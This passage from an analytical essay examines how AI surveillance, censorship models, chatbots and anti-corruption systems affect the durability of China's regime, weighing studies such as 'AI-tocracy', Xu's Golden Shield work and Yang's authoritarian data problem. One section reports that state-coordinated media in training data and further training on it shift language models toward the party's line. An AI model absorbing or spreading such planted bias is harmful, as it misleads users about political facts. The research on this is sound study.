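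This matters for any regime whose legitimacy rests on performance, and China now has a property crisis and high youth unemployment. Lind notes that many Chinese people are unhappy with the government's performance, while many are also proud of the country's rise and its technology. Without reliable opinion polls, she writes, outsiders can't tell how the two balance. She does not predict how the economy will do. National pride could sustain support through some years of slow growth. The Soviet Union also had its superpower status as a source of pride, and the regime fell after about two decades of stagnation.

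## China: facial recognition and local protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) argues that Chinese police buy facial recognition to contain unrest, and that their orders make the firms that sell it more innovative. The paper calls its results the first direct evidence on the political consequences of AI. Lind's argument about China assumes that political control slows economic growth, but in this industry the two may go together.

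"AI-tocracy" tests whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government control unrest, and whether purchases made for that purpose lead to more AI innovation. Its data on unrest come from GDELT, a database that automatically extracts events from news reports around the world. The researchers used it to identify 9,267 incidents in China between 2014 and 2020, which they sorted into protests, public demands and threats, such as calls for a boycott. They then searched nearly 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, and found 28,023 contracts with the police and other security bodies. In one of these, a city police department in Heilongjiang, in the north-east, ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

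The comparisons are between prefectures, the level of government between a province and a county, from one quarter to the next.

### Unrest leads to purchases

When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, or roughly 18 more incidents, its police signed roughly 0.7 more facial recognition contracts in the next quarter. That is an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations, and the average was 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then declined, which suggests that the police were reacting to the unrest.

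A third factor could still have caused both. A local building boom, for example, might cause land disputes and also increase the government's budget. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but which the police can't control. They combined 18 weather measurements, such as rain, wind and visibility, with one another and with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. An algorithm kept the combinations that best predicted local unrest. One of the strongest predictors was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere.

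Using only the unrest that these conditions predicted, they found a larger effect on purchases, about 0.38 standard deviations. That figure is probably high, because the method splits the data at random and the median result across 100 splits was 0.24.

The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying facial recognition, they hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Even at this early stage, software was replacing some of the people a regime needs to carry out its orders.

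### Do the purchases reduce unrest?

Beraja and colleagues compared how prefectures with different amounts of police AI responded to similar weather. Directly comparing prefectures with more and less facial recognition would give the wrong answer, because the police buy it where there is trouble.

If thundery days with unrest elsewhere added ten incidents in a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, they would add roughly seven and a half in a prefecture with a stock one standard deviation larger. They would add roughly four where the police had built up both AI and cameras. Cameras without facial recognition made no clear difference, so the effect seems to come from the ability to identify people.

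This supports a causal reading because the weather in a given quarter affects unrest but is unrelated to a prefecture's decisions to buy police AI. The study measures how much unrest changes in each prefecture in response. But police AI was not randomly assigned, and prefectures with a lot of it might also have better-run police forces or more ambitious leaders, either of which could dampen unrest.

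Beraja and colleagues tested several of these alternatives. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and state banks, did not significantly weaken the effect of the weather. Neither did a history of unrest or the promotion prospects of local leaders. Accounting for police hiring barely changed the result.

The evidence is still weaker than the headline finding suggests. The main estimate is borderline statistically significant, though somewhat more so with more controls. The estimate for AI outside the police has the same sign and is about a fifth as large, and the difference could be due to chance.

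The effect also appears mainly in quarters when the weather favours unrest. In an average quarter, the same model implies that a prefecture with one standard deviation more police AI has only about 0.15 fewer incidents, against an average of 2.4. Prefectures with large stocks of both AI and cameras actually had more unrest in average quarters. Police buy the technology in response to unrest, so this need not mean that it backfired, but it does mean we do not know how much unrest it prevented overall. *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges* (Dizikes 2023), MIT's own account of the work, quotes the researchers as acknowledging that they "cannot directly estimate the effect".

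### From fewer incidents to a longer-lived regime

News reports are an imperfect record of protest in a country that censors its press. Beraja and colleagues reply that the authorities have generally not censored news of local unrest, that other sources such as Radio Free Asia give similar counts, and that the results hold when protests, demands and threats are analysed separately. But if facial recognition helps police break up a gathering within minutes, journalists may never hear of it, and the records would show less unrest even if people were just as willing to protest. About three quarters of the incidents the study counts as unrest were demands or threats rather than street protests.

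People who feared the cameras in one city may also have protested in the next one, gone online or waited a year. A delay of a few weeks would not show up in quarterly totals, but a longer one would look like a drop in protests. The study's spillover tests cover software firms, not protests in neighbouring prefectures.

The study does not measure regime survival, and could not, because a single regime governed China throughout. In a footnote, it warns against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI. A rough calculation shows how much the effect might matter if it did carry over to regime survival. Protest accounted for about 23 per cent of regime falls after 2000, or roughly 0.85 percentage points of the 3.7 per cent annual collapse risk. If facial recognition cut that part by a quarter, the risk would fall to about 3.5 per cent and the median lifetime would rise from about 18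 years to between 19 and 20. A 60 per cent cut would raise the median to about 21 or 22 years.

Those figures assume that a tool that weakens local protests also weakens the national movements that bring down governments. The tool might work better against national movements, by stopping the first few protesters before others join them, as in Kuran's model. But a movement that spreads to many cities at once strains the police everywhere, which might make the tool less effective.

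Carrozza and colleagues report that incidents in the China Dissent Monitor, a record of protests, have kept rising as digital control has deepened. Digital control may still deter some protests if grievances have grown faster than the police's ability to suppress them, or if the monitor has become better at finding protests.

Suppressing small protests also has a drawback for the central government. Some scholars cited by Beraja and colleagues think news of local unrest helps Beijing learn what local officials are hiding. If a mayor uses cameras to keep angry farmers off the streets, Beijing may never learn that he took their land.

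### What the contracts did for the firms

Beraja and colleagues studied how police orders affected innovation by following firms from the quarter they won their first contract with a security body in a prefecture with recent above-median unrest. Over the next two years these firms released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. About five of these were for commercial customers, such as a recognition system for shops, and three or four were for government. The firms had not been growing unusually fast beforehand. They also outperformed firms that had won contracts from other government bodies in places with as much unrest.

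The likely reason is that a firm working for the police gets access to far more images of faces than it could collect itself, and it can use what it learns to improve products for other customers. Winning a police contract also made firms 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large increase given that only about 1 per cent of such firms exported at all.

Beraja and colleagues describe a cycle in which unrest leads to purchases, purchases improve AI, and better AI strengthens control. Their result is good evidence about one industry. The number of registered products is a poor measure of their quality, and the researchers call most of them minor inventions. They could not test whether the spending on surveillance drew engineers away from other fields. A successful surveillance industry does little to offset the costs of control in the rest of the economy.

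### More arrests, less welfare

Surveillance also changes how a government treats people who have not protested. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that dictators spend on welfare partly because they don't know who their enemies are. A few radicals are ready to start a protest, and many moderates might join them. If the police cannot tell them apart, it makes sense to keep the moderates content with clinics, pensions and farm subsidies. Once the police can identify the radicals, arresting them costs less than providing these benefits.

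Xu tested this on about 3,000 Chinese counties, using the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system that the government introduced in stages. By 2005 about 40 prefectures had finished its first phase, which linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a police list bought a train ticket to Beijing to petition the government, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop them. A later phase put street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012.

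Xu compared changes in spending and arrests in counties that had the system with changes over the same years in counties that did not. In the first phase, spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose by 11.6 per cent more in counties with the system. A different method, which allows for each county's past spending, gives 3.6 per cent. Xu treats the two estimates as upper and lower limits.

The camera phase added about 0.1 political prisoners per county per year, which Xu describes as almost doubling the average of 0.13. The numbers come from a list that human rights groups helped compile. It has only 4,531 usable entries over 12 years, so many arrests are probably missing.

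Spending to win support grew more slowly. After the first phase, a county with the system spent about 29 million yuan a year more on security than it otherwise would have, but about 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture. These shortfalls together exceeded the extra security spending, so that spending alone does not explain them. Xu notes elsewhere that county leaders who save on welfare can spend the money on building projects that help their careers. In the camera phase, pilot counties also had 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds and lower grain production, although school enrolment and the number of welfare centres did not change significantly.

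The welfare results are less convincing than those on arrests. Xu uses crop production as a sign of government support for farmers, but production could also fall because a county is turning fields into suburbs. Adjusting for land area and the size of local industry, as Xu does, only partly deals with this. The data run from 1994 to 2017 and mostly predate facial recognition, so they show how better identification affects a government's choices but not the effects of today's systems.

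By 2017 the pilot counties were arresting no more people than the others. Xu suggests that the police may have already detained most active opponents, or that the rest may have learned to hide. These explanations have very different implications for how long the regime will last, and the data cannot show which is correct.

### What the trade could do to legitimacy

Welfare earns a government what Gerschewski calls specific support. A government that cuts welfare and relies more on arrests may not notice any loss of support while wages are rising. In a recession, the moderates would have less reason to stay loyal and would make up a larger share of the people the police had to watch. Relying on arrests, though cheaper, therefore seems to leave a regime more dependent on growth, and on its police if growth fails.

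Xu also accepts that more repression may increase preference falsification, but expects governments to limit this by keeping most arrests quiet and publicising a few as a warning.

Other evidence suggests that people tolerate digital surveillance quite well. In later experiments, summarised in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu found that digital surveillance and surveillance by people both deterred political participation. Xu concludes that digital surveillance can spread quickly without much resistance because it intrudes less. That would mean cameras damage trust less than the Stasi's informers did.

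Acceptance may depend on what people think the tools are for. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) asked more than 2,000 people in China about four kinds of digital control, including street cameras. They told some respondents that the state uses such tools to monitor or repress citizens, and people rejected some of the tools when the risks were more prominent. The survey was conducted online in an autocracy, so real opposition could be higher. Chen and Zhan also argue, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, that being watched makes people follow rules at first, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and learn what they can get away with.

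### The system in 2026

Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, puts the number of surveillance cameras in China at 700 million, one for every two people. For most of the past decade, software could match faces and licence plates, but officers had to watch the footage to find anything else.

Language models are making China's police cameras easier to search. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* summarises a Financial Times review of more than a dozen police procurement documents. Newer cameras from the Chinese firms Hikvision and Huawei combine image recognition with language models. An officer can type "a woman wearing a red hat" and the system finds the clips, whereas the older system needed a matching picture to search. The cameras are also designed to send alerts when a crowd forms or someone enters a restricted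 area. The upgrade followed a 2024 order from the minister of public security, Wang Xiaohong, after a series of violent attacks in public places.

The upgrade is cheap. Yaodu in Sichuan set aside 900,000 yuan, about $132,000, for 175 cameras with video analysis, according to Antena 3's *Algoritmul care te vede înainte să te miști*, a Romanian account of the same review. Another summary, The Insider's *FT*, gives budgets of about 1 to 10 million yuan per district, compared with around 300 billion yuan for all the first-generation equipment. If each of China's roughly 3,000 counties spent that much, the total would be 3 to 30 billion yuan, at most a tenth of the original cost. A regime short of money could therefore keep improving its surveillance long after it had to cut welfare.

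These documents are good evidence of what police forces are ordering, but not of how well it works. The claim that officers no longer need to review footage by hand comes from a Hikvision manager. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that firms at a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026 promoted cameras they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and "core motivation". A camera might plausibly estimate someone's pulse, but the claim about motivation is much more doubtful.

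Weber also describes a city management system that the computer company Lenovo launched in Yichang and Wuyishan in March 2025. In this system, one AI program directs others and can carry out decisions as well as suggest them. His sources are Chinese articles about the launch. In a scenario he labels hypothetical, such a system bans protesters from public transport and sends warnings to their friends. He writes that regimes relying on digital repression last longer, but the cross-national evidence for this is weak.

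*AI-empowered safety* (Ji, 2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, says AI is a main reason China is becoming safer and reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8 per cent in 2025. One year's police figures cannot show how much of that fall was due to AI.

According to the authorities, officers still make the final decisions. Weber quotes a Chinese police maxim, "digital assistants, not digital deciders", and adds that patrol robots may report suspicious behaviour but not arrest anyone. Hong Kong's police activated facial recognition across their SmartView camera network on 16 November 2026. *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the police have promised that officers will review whatever the system flags.

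Connecting this data is harder than collecting it. Cities bought their systems from different firms, and police software is often incompatible with that of other departments in the same city. The Beijing and Shanghai regions have begun to share data across provincial borders, under arrangements that cover about 283 million people, a fifth of the population. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a RAND study (Rinaldi and Mei, 2026), concludes that Xi has centralised political authority over internal security without unifying the bureaucracy that does the work. It calls AI "a workaround, not a restructuring" and warns that AI may create new vulnerabilities.

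Surveillance may leave the central leadership more exposed to blame. The security agencies have long tolerated complaints about local officials because these steer anger away from the leadership. Weber points out that this defence weakens if everyone knows that Beijing can see every street. People whose complaints go unanswered would then have reason to conclude that the leaders know about the problem and do not care.

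More data does not guarantee better judgement either. In the autumn of 2024, tens of thousands of students in Henan province began cycling 65 kilometres through the night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, many waving national flags. The authorities could watch the rides for weeks, but their popularity still surprised them. They let the rides grow until bicycles blocked the highway in early November, then abruptly banned the rides.

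## China: censorship models and the end of zero-Covid

Online censors can misjudge posts as badly as officials misjudged the Henan bicycle rides. Software can read every post on a Chinese platform, but it learns what to look for from posts that people dared to write. Some political scientists think this will stop AI from ever giving rulers the control they want. Others point to the protests just before China dropped its zero-Covid policy in 2022.

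### How platforms censor

The Chinese government makes internet companies censor their own users. ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* describes the usual method, in which software checks every post against a list of keywords and either removes a match or sends it to a person for review. Many firms employ thousands of people for this work at their own cost, according to China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025). Open Technology Fund's *A Silent, Silencing Industry* (2025) describes the jobs as low-skilled and badly paid.

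Users evade keyword filters with puns, homophones and euphemisms, so companies are adding programs that classify posts by meaning. China Media Project analysed part of a leaked dataset containing instructions for a language model to sort posts into categories for "public opinion monitoring", the official term for tracking what people say online.

Censorship also reaches private messages. In September 2025 a live broadcast picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), by the Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator Nathan Law, reports that a user of the messaging app WeChat then sent a colleague a joke about immortality. The joke stayed visible on the sender's computer but vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague. Law adds that human reviewers still decide ambiguous cases.

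### The authoritarian data problem

A censorship program learns from examples that people have labelled as acceptable or sensitive. If citizens are afraid to write sensitive posts, it has few of them to learn from. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, calls this the authoritarian data problem. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang argues that the more a state represses its citizens, the less useful information its training data contain and the worse its AI performs.

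An earlier study, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021), found that censorship changes what a program learns. It compared word embeddings, which represent each word by the contexts it appears in, from two Chinese-language encyclopedias. Baidu Baike operates inside China's censorship system, while China regularly blocks Chinese-language Wikipedia. The two sets of embeddings linked words about democracy, freedom and collective action to very different adjectives.

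Yang then tested whether censorship makes later censorship harder, in an experiment described in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023). Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, with a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company that he did not name. The model was less accurate where censorship and repression had been heavier. It lost still more accuracy in political crises, when people begin to write what they had kept to themselves.

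Suppose, for example, that a censorship program has been trained on thousands of harmless posts about grocery deliveries. During a lockdown, residents start writing about groceries to accuse the city government of leaving them hungry. Because the program has learned to treat groceries as a safe topic, it lets the posts through just when the censors most need it to work.

More posts from a censored platform barely helped, because they had the same gaps. Accuracy improved significantly when Yang added Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people had written more freely. But these posts fill the gaps only partly, because Chinese speakers abroad talk about different things, and Law notes that the coded language of Weibo may look nothing like a post on Twitter. He advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, so that censors cannot collect samples of coded speech from them.

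Better models should narrow the gap considerably. Developers train large language models on text from all over the world, so these models have already absorbed much of the foreign material that Yang had to add. They can also work out from context that an unfamiliar joke is about Xi. Text in Chinese would still be lopsided. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, counts over 27 million entries in Baidu Baike and 1.3 million in Chinese Wikipedia. A model that refuses to discuss politics may also be a poor judge of political posts, but a company could keep an uncensored version for its censors.

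Censorship models would still miss opinions that nobody writes down and symbols that protesters invent on the day. A censor can learn a new symbol within hours of seeing it, but it is much harder to learn how many people silently agree with the person who used it.

Deletion accuracy is also only one measure of a censorship system's value. Cao, Li and Yue (2025) tested a system sold by a leading Chinese internet company and found a notable gap between its decisions and those of human censors. They think its main strength is profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. A system that misreads a post may still help the police identify who belongs to a group.

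A reader who commented on Farrell's article doubted that any of this matters much for survival. The party has ruled since 1949 with imperfect knowledge of public opinion, and the commenter attributes its survival to its revolutionary origins, which produced a loyal elite and tied the army closely to the party. This is a fair objection to treating a blind spot as fatal, and rulers also have other sources of information, such as private opinion polls and petitions. But poor information has hurt autocracies before, and a leader who believes software has solved the problem may stop using the older sources.

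### The calibration dilemma

Even with good data, someone has to decide how suspicious a person must look before the system raises an alarm. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A lower threshold catches more real opponents but also flags more innocent people, who may then turn against the regime.

The problem is worse because opponents are rare. Suppose a city has 1,000,000 adults, 100 of whom are organising protests, and a system classifies 99 per cent of each group correctly. It flags 99 organisers and 1 per cent of everyone else, which is 9,999 people. Fewer than one in 100 of the people it flags is an organiser.

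The table compares this system with a stricter threshold and with two better systems. The error rates are invented.

| System | Organisers flagged | Others flagged | Organisers as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 99% of the time | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Same system, stricter threshold: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 70 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Right 99.9% of the time | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Right 99.99% of the time | 100 | 100 | 50% |

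The dilemma depends on how far errors can fall. If the error rate fell a hundredfold, the list would shrink from about 10,000 names to 200, few enough for a city's police to check by hand. Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic is therefore too strong.

There are good reasons to doubt that they can fall that far. People learn which signals attract attention, so they leave their phones at home or change their slang, while the system still relies on data about their old habits. Local officials may hide alerts to make their district look calm, or inflate them to look vigilant, and the firms that sell the software overstate its accuracy. Some people who will march next month have not yet decided to, so today's records cannot contain that decision.

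Police could run a second check on everyone the system flags. If this check were also right 99 per cent of the time and its errors were independent of the first system's, it would cut the 9,999 false alarms to about 100 and lose only one more organiser. But the errors would probably overlap, because a lawyer who defends dissidents looks like an organiser in both her phone and travel records.

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is much more reliable at confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect than at picking out unknown opponents from the whole population. The calibration dilemma applies mainly to the search for unknown opponents. Beraja and colleagues' evidence that police AI weakens local unrest comes from facial recognition, which is used to confirm identities.

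How much a false alarm harms the regime depends on what happens to the person wrongly flagged. Jennifer Pan, a Stanford political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, argues that Chinese officials will accept many false alarms to avoid missing a single real threat. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex interviewed both Pan and Molly Roberts of the University of California, San Diego, who worked with Yang on the encyclopedia study. Pan expects little backlash if the mistakes hurt only a small share of the population, or if people feel safer on the street. Roberts adds that a more accurate system may provoke less anger, which would strengthen it.

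Censors' mistakes may even help them. *Censoring the Small Stuff* summarises political scientist Zirui Yang's work on why Chinese citizens express so little opposition to censorship. Yang argues that when censors also delete non-political material, people come to see deletion as normal. Wrongly detaining someone is riskier for the government than wrongly deleting a recipe, because it can turn a whole family against the government.

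A more accurate system would reduce these problems, but someone would still have to choose the threshold, and officials who fear blame for unrest would tend to set it low. The regime also faces what Lian calls the last-mile problem, the gap between detecting opponents and getting people to act against them.

### The end of zero-Covid

Anastasopoulos and Lian use the end of zero-Covid as their main example. For nearly three years Chinese officials enforced strict lockdowns to stop outbreaks. A Health Code system rated people green, yellow or red, and the colour could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. Some people with a red code were quarantined without a clear explanation or any workable way to appeal. In 2022, when thousands of savers were trying to recover deposits from rural banks in Henan after a corruption scandal, local officials reportedly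 turned depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to protest.

Anger grew during 2022. *Digital Public Opinion in China* (Yu and Zhang, 2026) analysed 68,698 Weibo posts from that year's Shanghai lockdown and found that governance was the most prominent theme and that people viewed it negatively. In October someone attacked the "dictator" in banners hung on Beijing's Sitong Bridge. In November people in several cities protested against the lockdowns, some with political demands. Many held up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without using forbidden words.

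On 7 December the government announced its broadest easing since the pandemic began. State media stopped calling for a "people's war" against the virus and began reassuring people that it had weakened. Meanwhile the authorities detained or pressured some of the protesters and suppressed discussion of what had happened.

Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens control, meets a backlash and then abruptly loosens it. *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, a University of Georgia summary of their work, says that AI-enabled monitoring caused unrest by flagging enormous numbers of people as potential risks.

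The Health Code is weak evidence that AI failed. It was meant to sort people by infection risk, not politics, so a wrong red code was a public-health error rather than a failed attempt to find dissidents. In Henan the software worked as officials directed. Pan attributes the backlash to the lockdowns, which by late 2022 were damaging the daily lives of a large share of the population.

The blank paper is better evidence and closely fits Yang's argument. A text filter had nothing to match, and the symbol appeared in several cities before the censors could contain it. But this advantage was temporary, because censors can add photographs of blank sheets to a filter once they know what the sheets mean. The authorities also suppressed public memorials afterwards, so they must have been able to recognise them.

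The view that the policy failed is more convincing. In the Shanghai posts, people complained about the lockdown on a censored platform months before the protests, so the government did not need better software to learn that they were unhappy. Leaders kept the policy until economic and administrative strain had built up and people were protesting in the streets. We can't tell how much the protests contributed to the reversal, since the strain might have forced it without them.

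The regime also probably made itself safer by ending the lockdowns. In Kuran's terms, this raised the threshold for protest among everyone who was angry only about lockdowns. The party lost some credibility but no power. East Germany's rulers also made a concession in 1989, but theirs was to loosen travel restrictions, and they needed a closed border to keep their citizens in the country.

The word "whiplash" fits the pandemic rules better than the surveillance. If false alarms had forced the regime to recalibrate its search for opponents, it should have watched people less after the protests. Instead, as Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves point out, it relaxed the health rules and pursued the protesters. The end of zero-Covid is therefore better evidence that a regime can survive a large mistake by dropping an unpopular policy than it is evidence that AI errors endanger the regime. A grievance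 over jobs or pensions would be more expensive to resolve, and the party cannot allow free elections and remain in power.

### What Chinese chatbots may tell people

Censorship removes what people write, while a chatbot also supplies an answer. Chinese chatbots avoid banned topics because the government requires companies to censor every model on the domestic market. Pan says the models clearly changed once the policy came in. The internet regulator regularly publishes the corrections it has ordered technology companies to make.

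Some of the text that developers train on has already been censored, and companies add further filters to the finished product. When Pan was using the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to plan a family visit to the Great Wall, the conversation reached Mao Zedong and the application deleted the whole chat, including the ticket prices. Deleting a chat at least shows users that something is off limits. According to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), users who search for certain topics on Weibo, which has built DeepSeek into its service, get the official version instead.

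Roberts thinks chatbots are making information more centralised again, as it was when most people relied on a few television channels. China can block ChatGPT and supervise the few companies whose models most people use instead. This may help the regime more than deleting posts faster.

The party's influence also reaches foreign chatbots. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* compared an open collection of web text with Chinese state-coordinated media and found matches in 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language documents, or 3.1 million of them. That is about 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention the party's plenary meetings, 24 per cent matched.

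When the researchers trained an open model further on state-coordinated media, its answers about Chinese institutions and leaders became more positive. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports that after one such update the model answered that China is a democratic country, but cautions that recently added documents have an unusually strong influence. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers also sent American models 6,051 prompts about 37 countries. The models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably in those countries' main languages than in English. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a Chinese reader who gets past the national firewall may still receive some of the party's version of events from American models.

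China's industrial strategy weakens its control over chatbots because, as Pan notes, anyone with the skill can retrain an openly released model to remove some of its political limits. Roberts suggests that activists could use AI for work that once needed an organisation, such as searching millions of government documents for evidence of corruption.

Chatbots might also ease the authoritarian data problem. People ask chatbots things they would never post, so a government with access to those conversations could learn much about what they really think. It would probably have to avoid punishing people for their questions, because users who heard of arrests would soon ask safer ones.

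### Persuasion and legitimacy

A regime that could change people's beliefs would have less need to repress people. The best evidence that AI can change minds comes from a British study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covers 18,978 conversations in four experiments. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

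The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. This helps propagandists, because false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

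But five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If the AI effect shrank at a steady rate, it halved about every three and a half months, although it may well have faded faster at first. In another experiment, AI raised charity donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did, but it had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

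Pan doubts that such effects will carry over to ordinary life, because in an election many parties would use the same tools and people have limited attention. Roberts says that studies of messages tailored to individuals have not found large effects so far, though tailoring could matter for a few important people. She also wonders whether people will learn to discount AI-written material. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge some of the same limits. Their participants were paid volunteers, and the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is hard to reproduce outside a study.

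Pan's point about competition applies less in China, where the state decides which parties may speak and which models people may use. She also argues that anyone who controls a small number of widely used models has a lot of influence. A chatbot also gets people's attention more easily than a poster or a news bulletin does, because users come to it with their own questions.

Distrust may limit the effect more. British participants had little reason to think the AI spoke for their government, while Chinese users know that the party supervises their chatbots. Rory Truex, a China scholar who conducted the interview, found in unpublished work that readers of the *People's Daily* recognise its bias and adjust for it. Chinese users may treat chatbots the same way, although studies that labelled messages as AI-generated have not found that the label made the messages less persuasive.

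Better models could make persuasion cheaper and more frequent, and frequency matters if the effect of each conversation wears off within months. But they would not change what people experience for themselves, so AI persuasion seems more likely to strengthen what Gerschewski calls diffuse support, such as pride in the nation, than specific support, which depends on wages and services. The British participants were mostly arguing about policies rather than about something they were living through, such as being confined to their flats. Years of one-sided conversation might have a larger effect than a few survey sessions, but the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, though longer than earlier ones, does not show whether they would.

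## AI against official corruption: China's Zero Trust programme and Albania's Diella

People who have to bribe a doctor, or who watch the mayor's brother build a bad road, learn about corruption whatever a chatbot tells them. A government could use AI to find the officials responsible, which ought to please the public and save money. But many autocrats rely on corrupt officials to stay in power and may not want to catch all of them.

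### A payment and a hold

Suppose a provincial boss gives his brother a road contract for 130 million yuan when an honest firm would have charged 100 million. The extra 30 million goes from the public to the boss's family. The public will be angry if it finds out, but the family would probably lose such favours under another government, so the boss has a reason to defend this one. A ruler who has the invoices can also jail him at any time.

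Samuel Huntington made part of this argument in 1968, when he wrote that corruption gives concrete benefits to groups that might otherwise feel thoroughly alienated from society (quoted in Huhe, Chen and Chen, 2022, *Flies, tigers, and the leviathan*). These benefits may help explain why corrupt autocracies have tended to be more stable than cleaner ones.

Ministerial posts and high salaries also buy loyalty, but a ruler can't easily prosecute someone for accepting them. Accepting a bribe is a crime, and Burma's generals used bribes both to reward people and as grounds for prosecuting them.

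The arrangement works best if the ruler knows who is stealing and how much. Subordinates hide their thefts from him too, and may take more than he means to allow. Better detection is therefore useful even to a ruler who does not intend to end corruption.

### Zero Trust

The main account of a Chinese attempt to detect official corruption automatically is Stephen Chen's 2019 article in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*. Chen reported that the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies had developed Zero Trust together, and that it could search more than 150 protected databases in central and local governments.

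Disciplinary officials first trained the program by labelling unusual entries in the data by hand. It then mapped each official's social relationships and checked for signs such as a jump in bank savings, a new car, or a bid for a government contract in the name of the official, a relative or a friend. For each sign it estimated the probability of corruption and alerted the authorities if the estimate passed a set threshold. A superior could then contact the official.

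Falsifying one record was often not enough to escape detection, because the system compared several sources. If a village received money for a road, satellite images could help show whether anyone had built it. The Soviet ministries had avoided this kind of cross-checking by keeping their computers separate.

Finding corrupt officials is probably easier than finding unknown dissidents, because corrupt officials are more common. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 officials are corrupt and a system classifies 99 per cent of both corrupt and honest officials correctly. It would flag about 50 corrupt officials and 10 honest ones. In the earlier example, the same accuracy gave about 100 false alarms for each protest organiser. Chen gives no error rate for Zero Trust. One researcher told him that it was right in most cases but bad at explaining why it had flagged someone, so people had to check its results.

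By 2019 Zero Trust had caught 8,721 officials committing offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. The system ran in only 30 counties and cities, about 1 per cent of the country's administrative area, which were relatively poor and far from the centres of power. According to one researcher, the aim of this limited rollout was to avoid large-scale resistance among bureaucrats, especially the most powerful.

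In his headline, Chen asks whether officials were turning the system off because it was too efficient. The figures give little support for that. He cites an estimate that the party had disciplined more than 1.4 million people since 2012. If they were spread evenly across the country, more than 14,000 would be in the 1 per cent that the pilot covered, and Zero Trust caught fewer than that. The comparison is rough, since the pilot areas may have had fewer officials than average, but it doesn't suggest that the system found far more culprits than ordinary investigators did.

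Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan province, had nevertheless switched off Zero Trust. One researcher said that local governments "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". Some officials objected that no law authorised a computer to read sensitive databases. In Xiushui county, in Jiangxi, a disciplinary official said that nobody handed over data willingly, although people usually complied "with a bit of pressure". Zhang Yi, a disciplinary official in Ningxiang, said his agency still used the system but was under enormous pressure. The officials whom Zero Trust monitored seem to have had a good deal of influence over whether it kept running.

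All of this comes from one newspaper article. Zhang is the only participant Chen names, and Chen cites nobody outside the programme who had checked the count of 8,721. The anonymous researchers also had a reason to say that the system worked well and that the officials it targeted had sabotaged it. Later accounts tend to repeat the article, so it is unclear whether any county still uses Zero Trust.

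The party is still interested in the idea. In January 2025 Xi Jinping called for more tools against graft at a meeting of the party's top anti-corruption body, the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection. Guidelines on using AI to detect corruption in public bidding followed, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. That same month investigators in Zhejiang detained Feng Jiang, an administrator of state-owned assets, after AI flagged several tenders. They found that he had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to help them bribe the committees judging the bids. The case comes from a documentary series on state television, which was unlikely to show the system's mistakes.

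### The campaign since 2012

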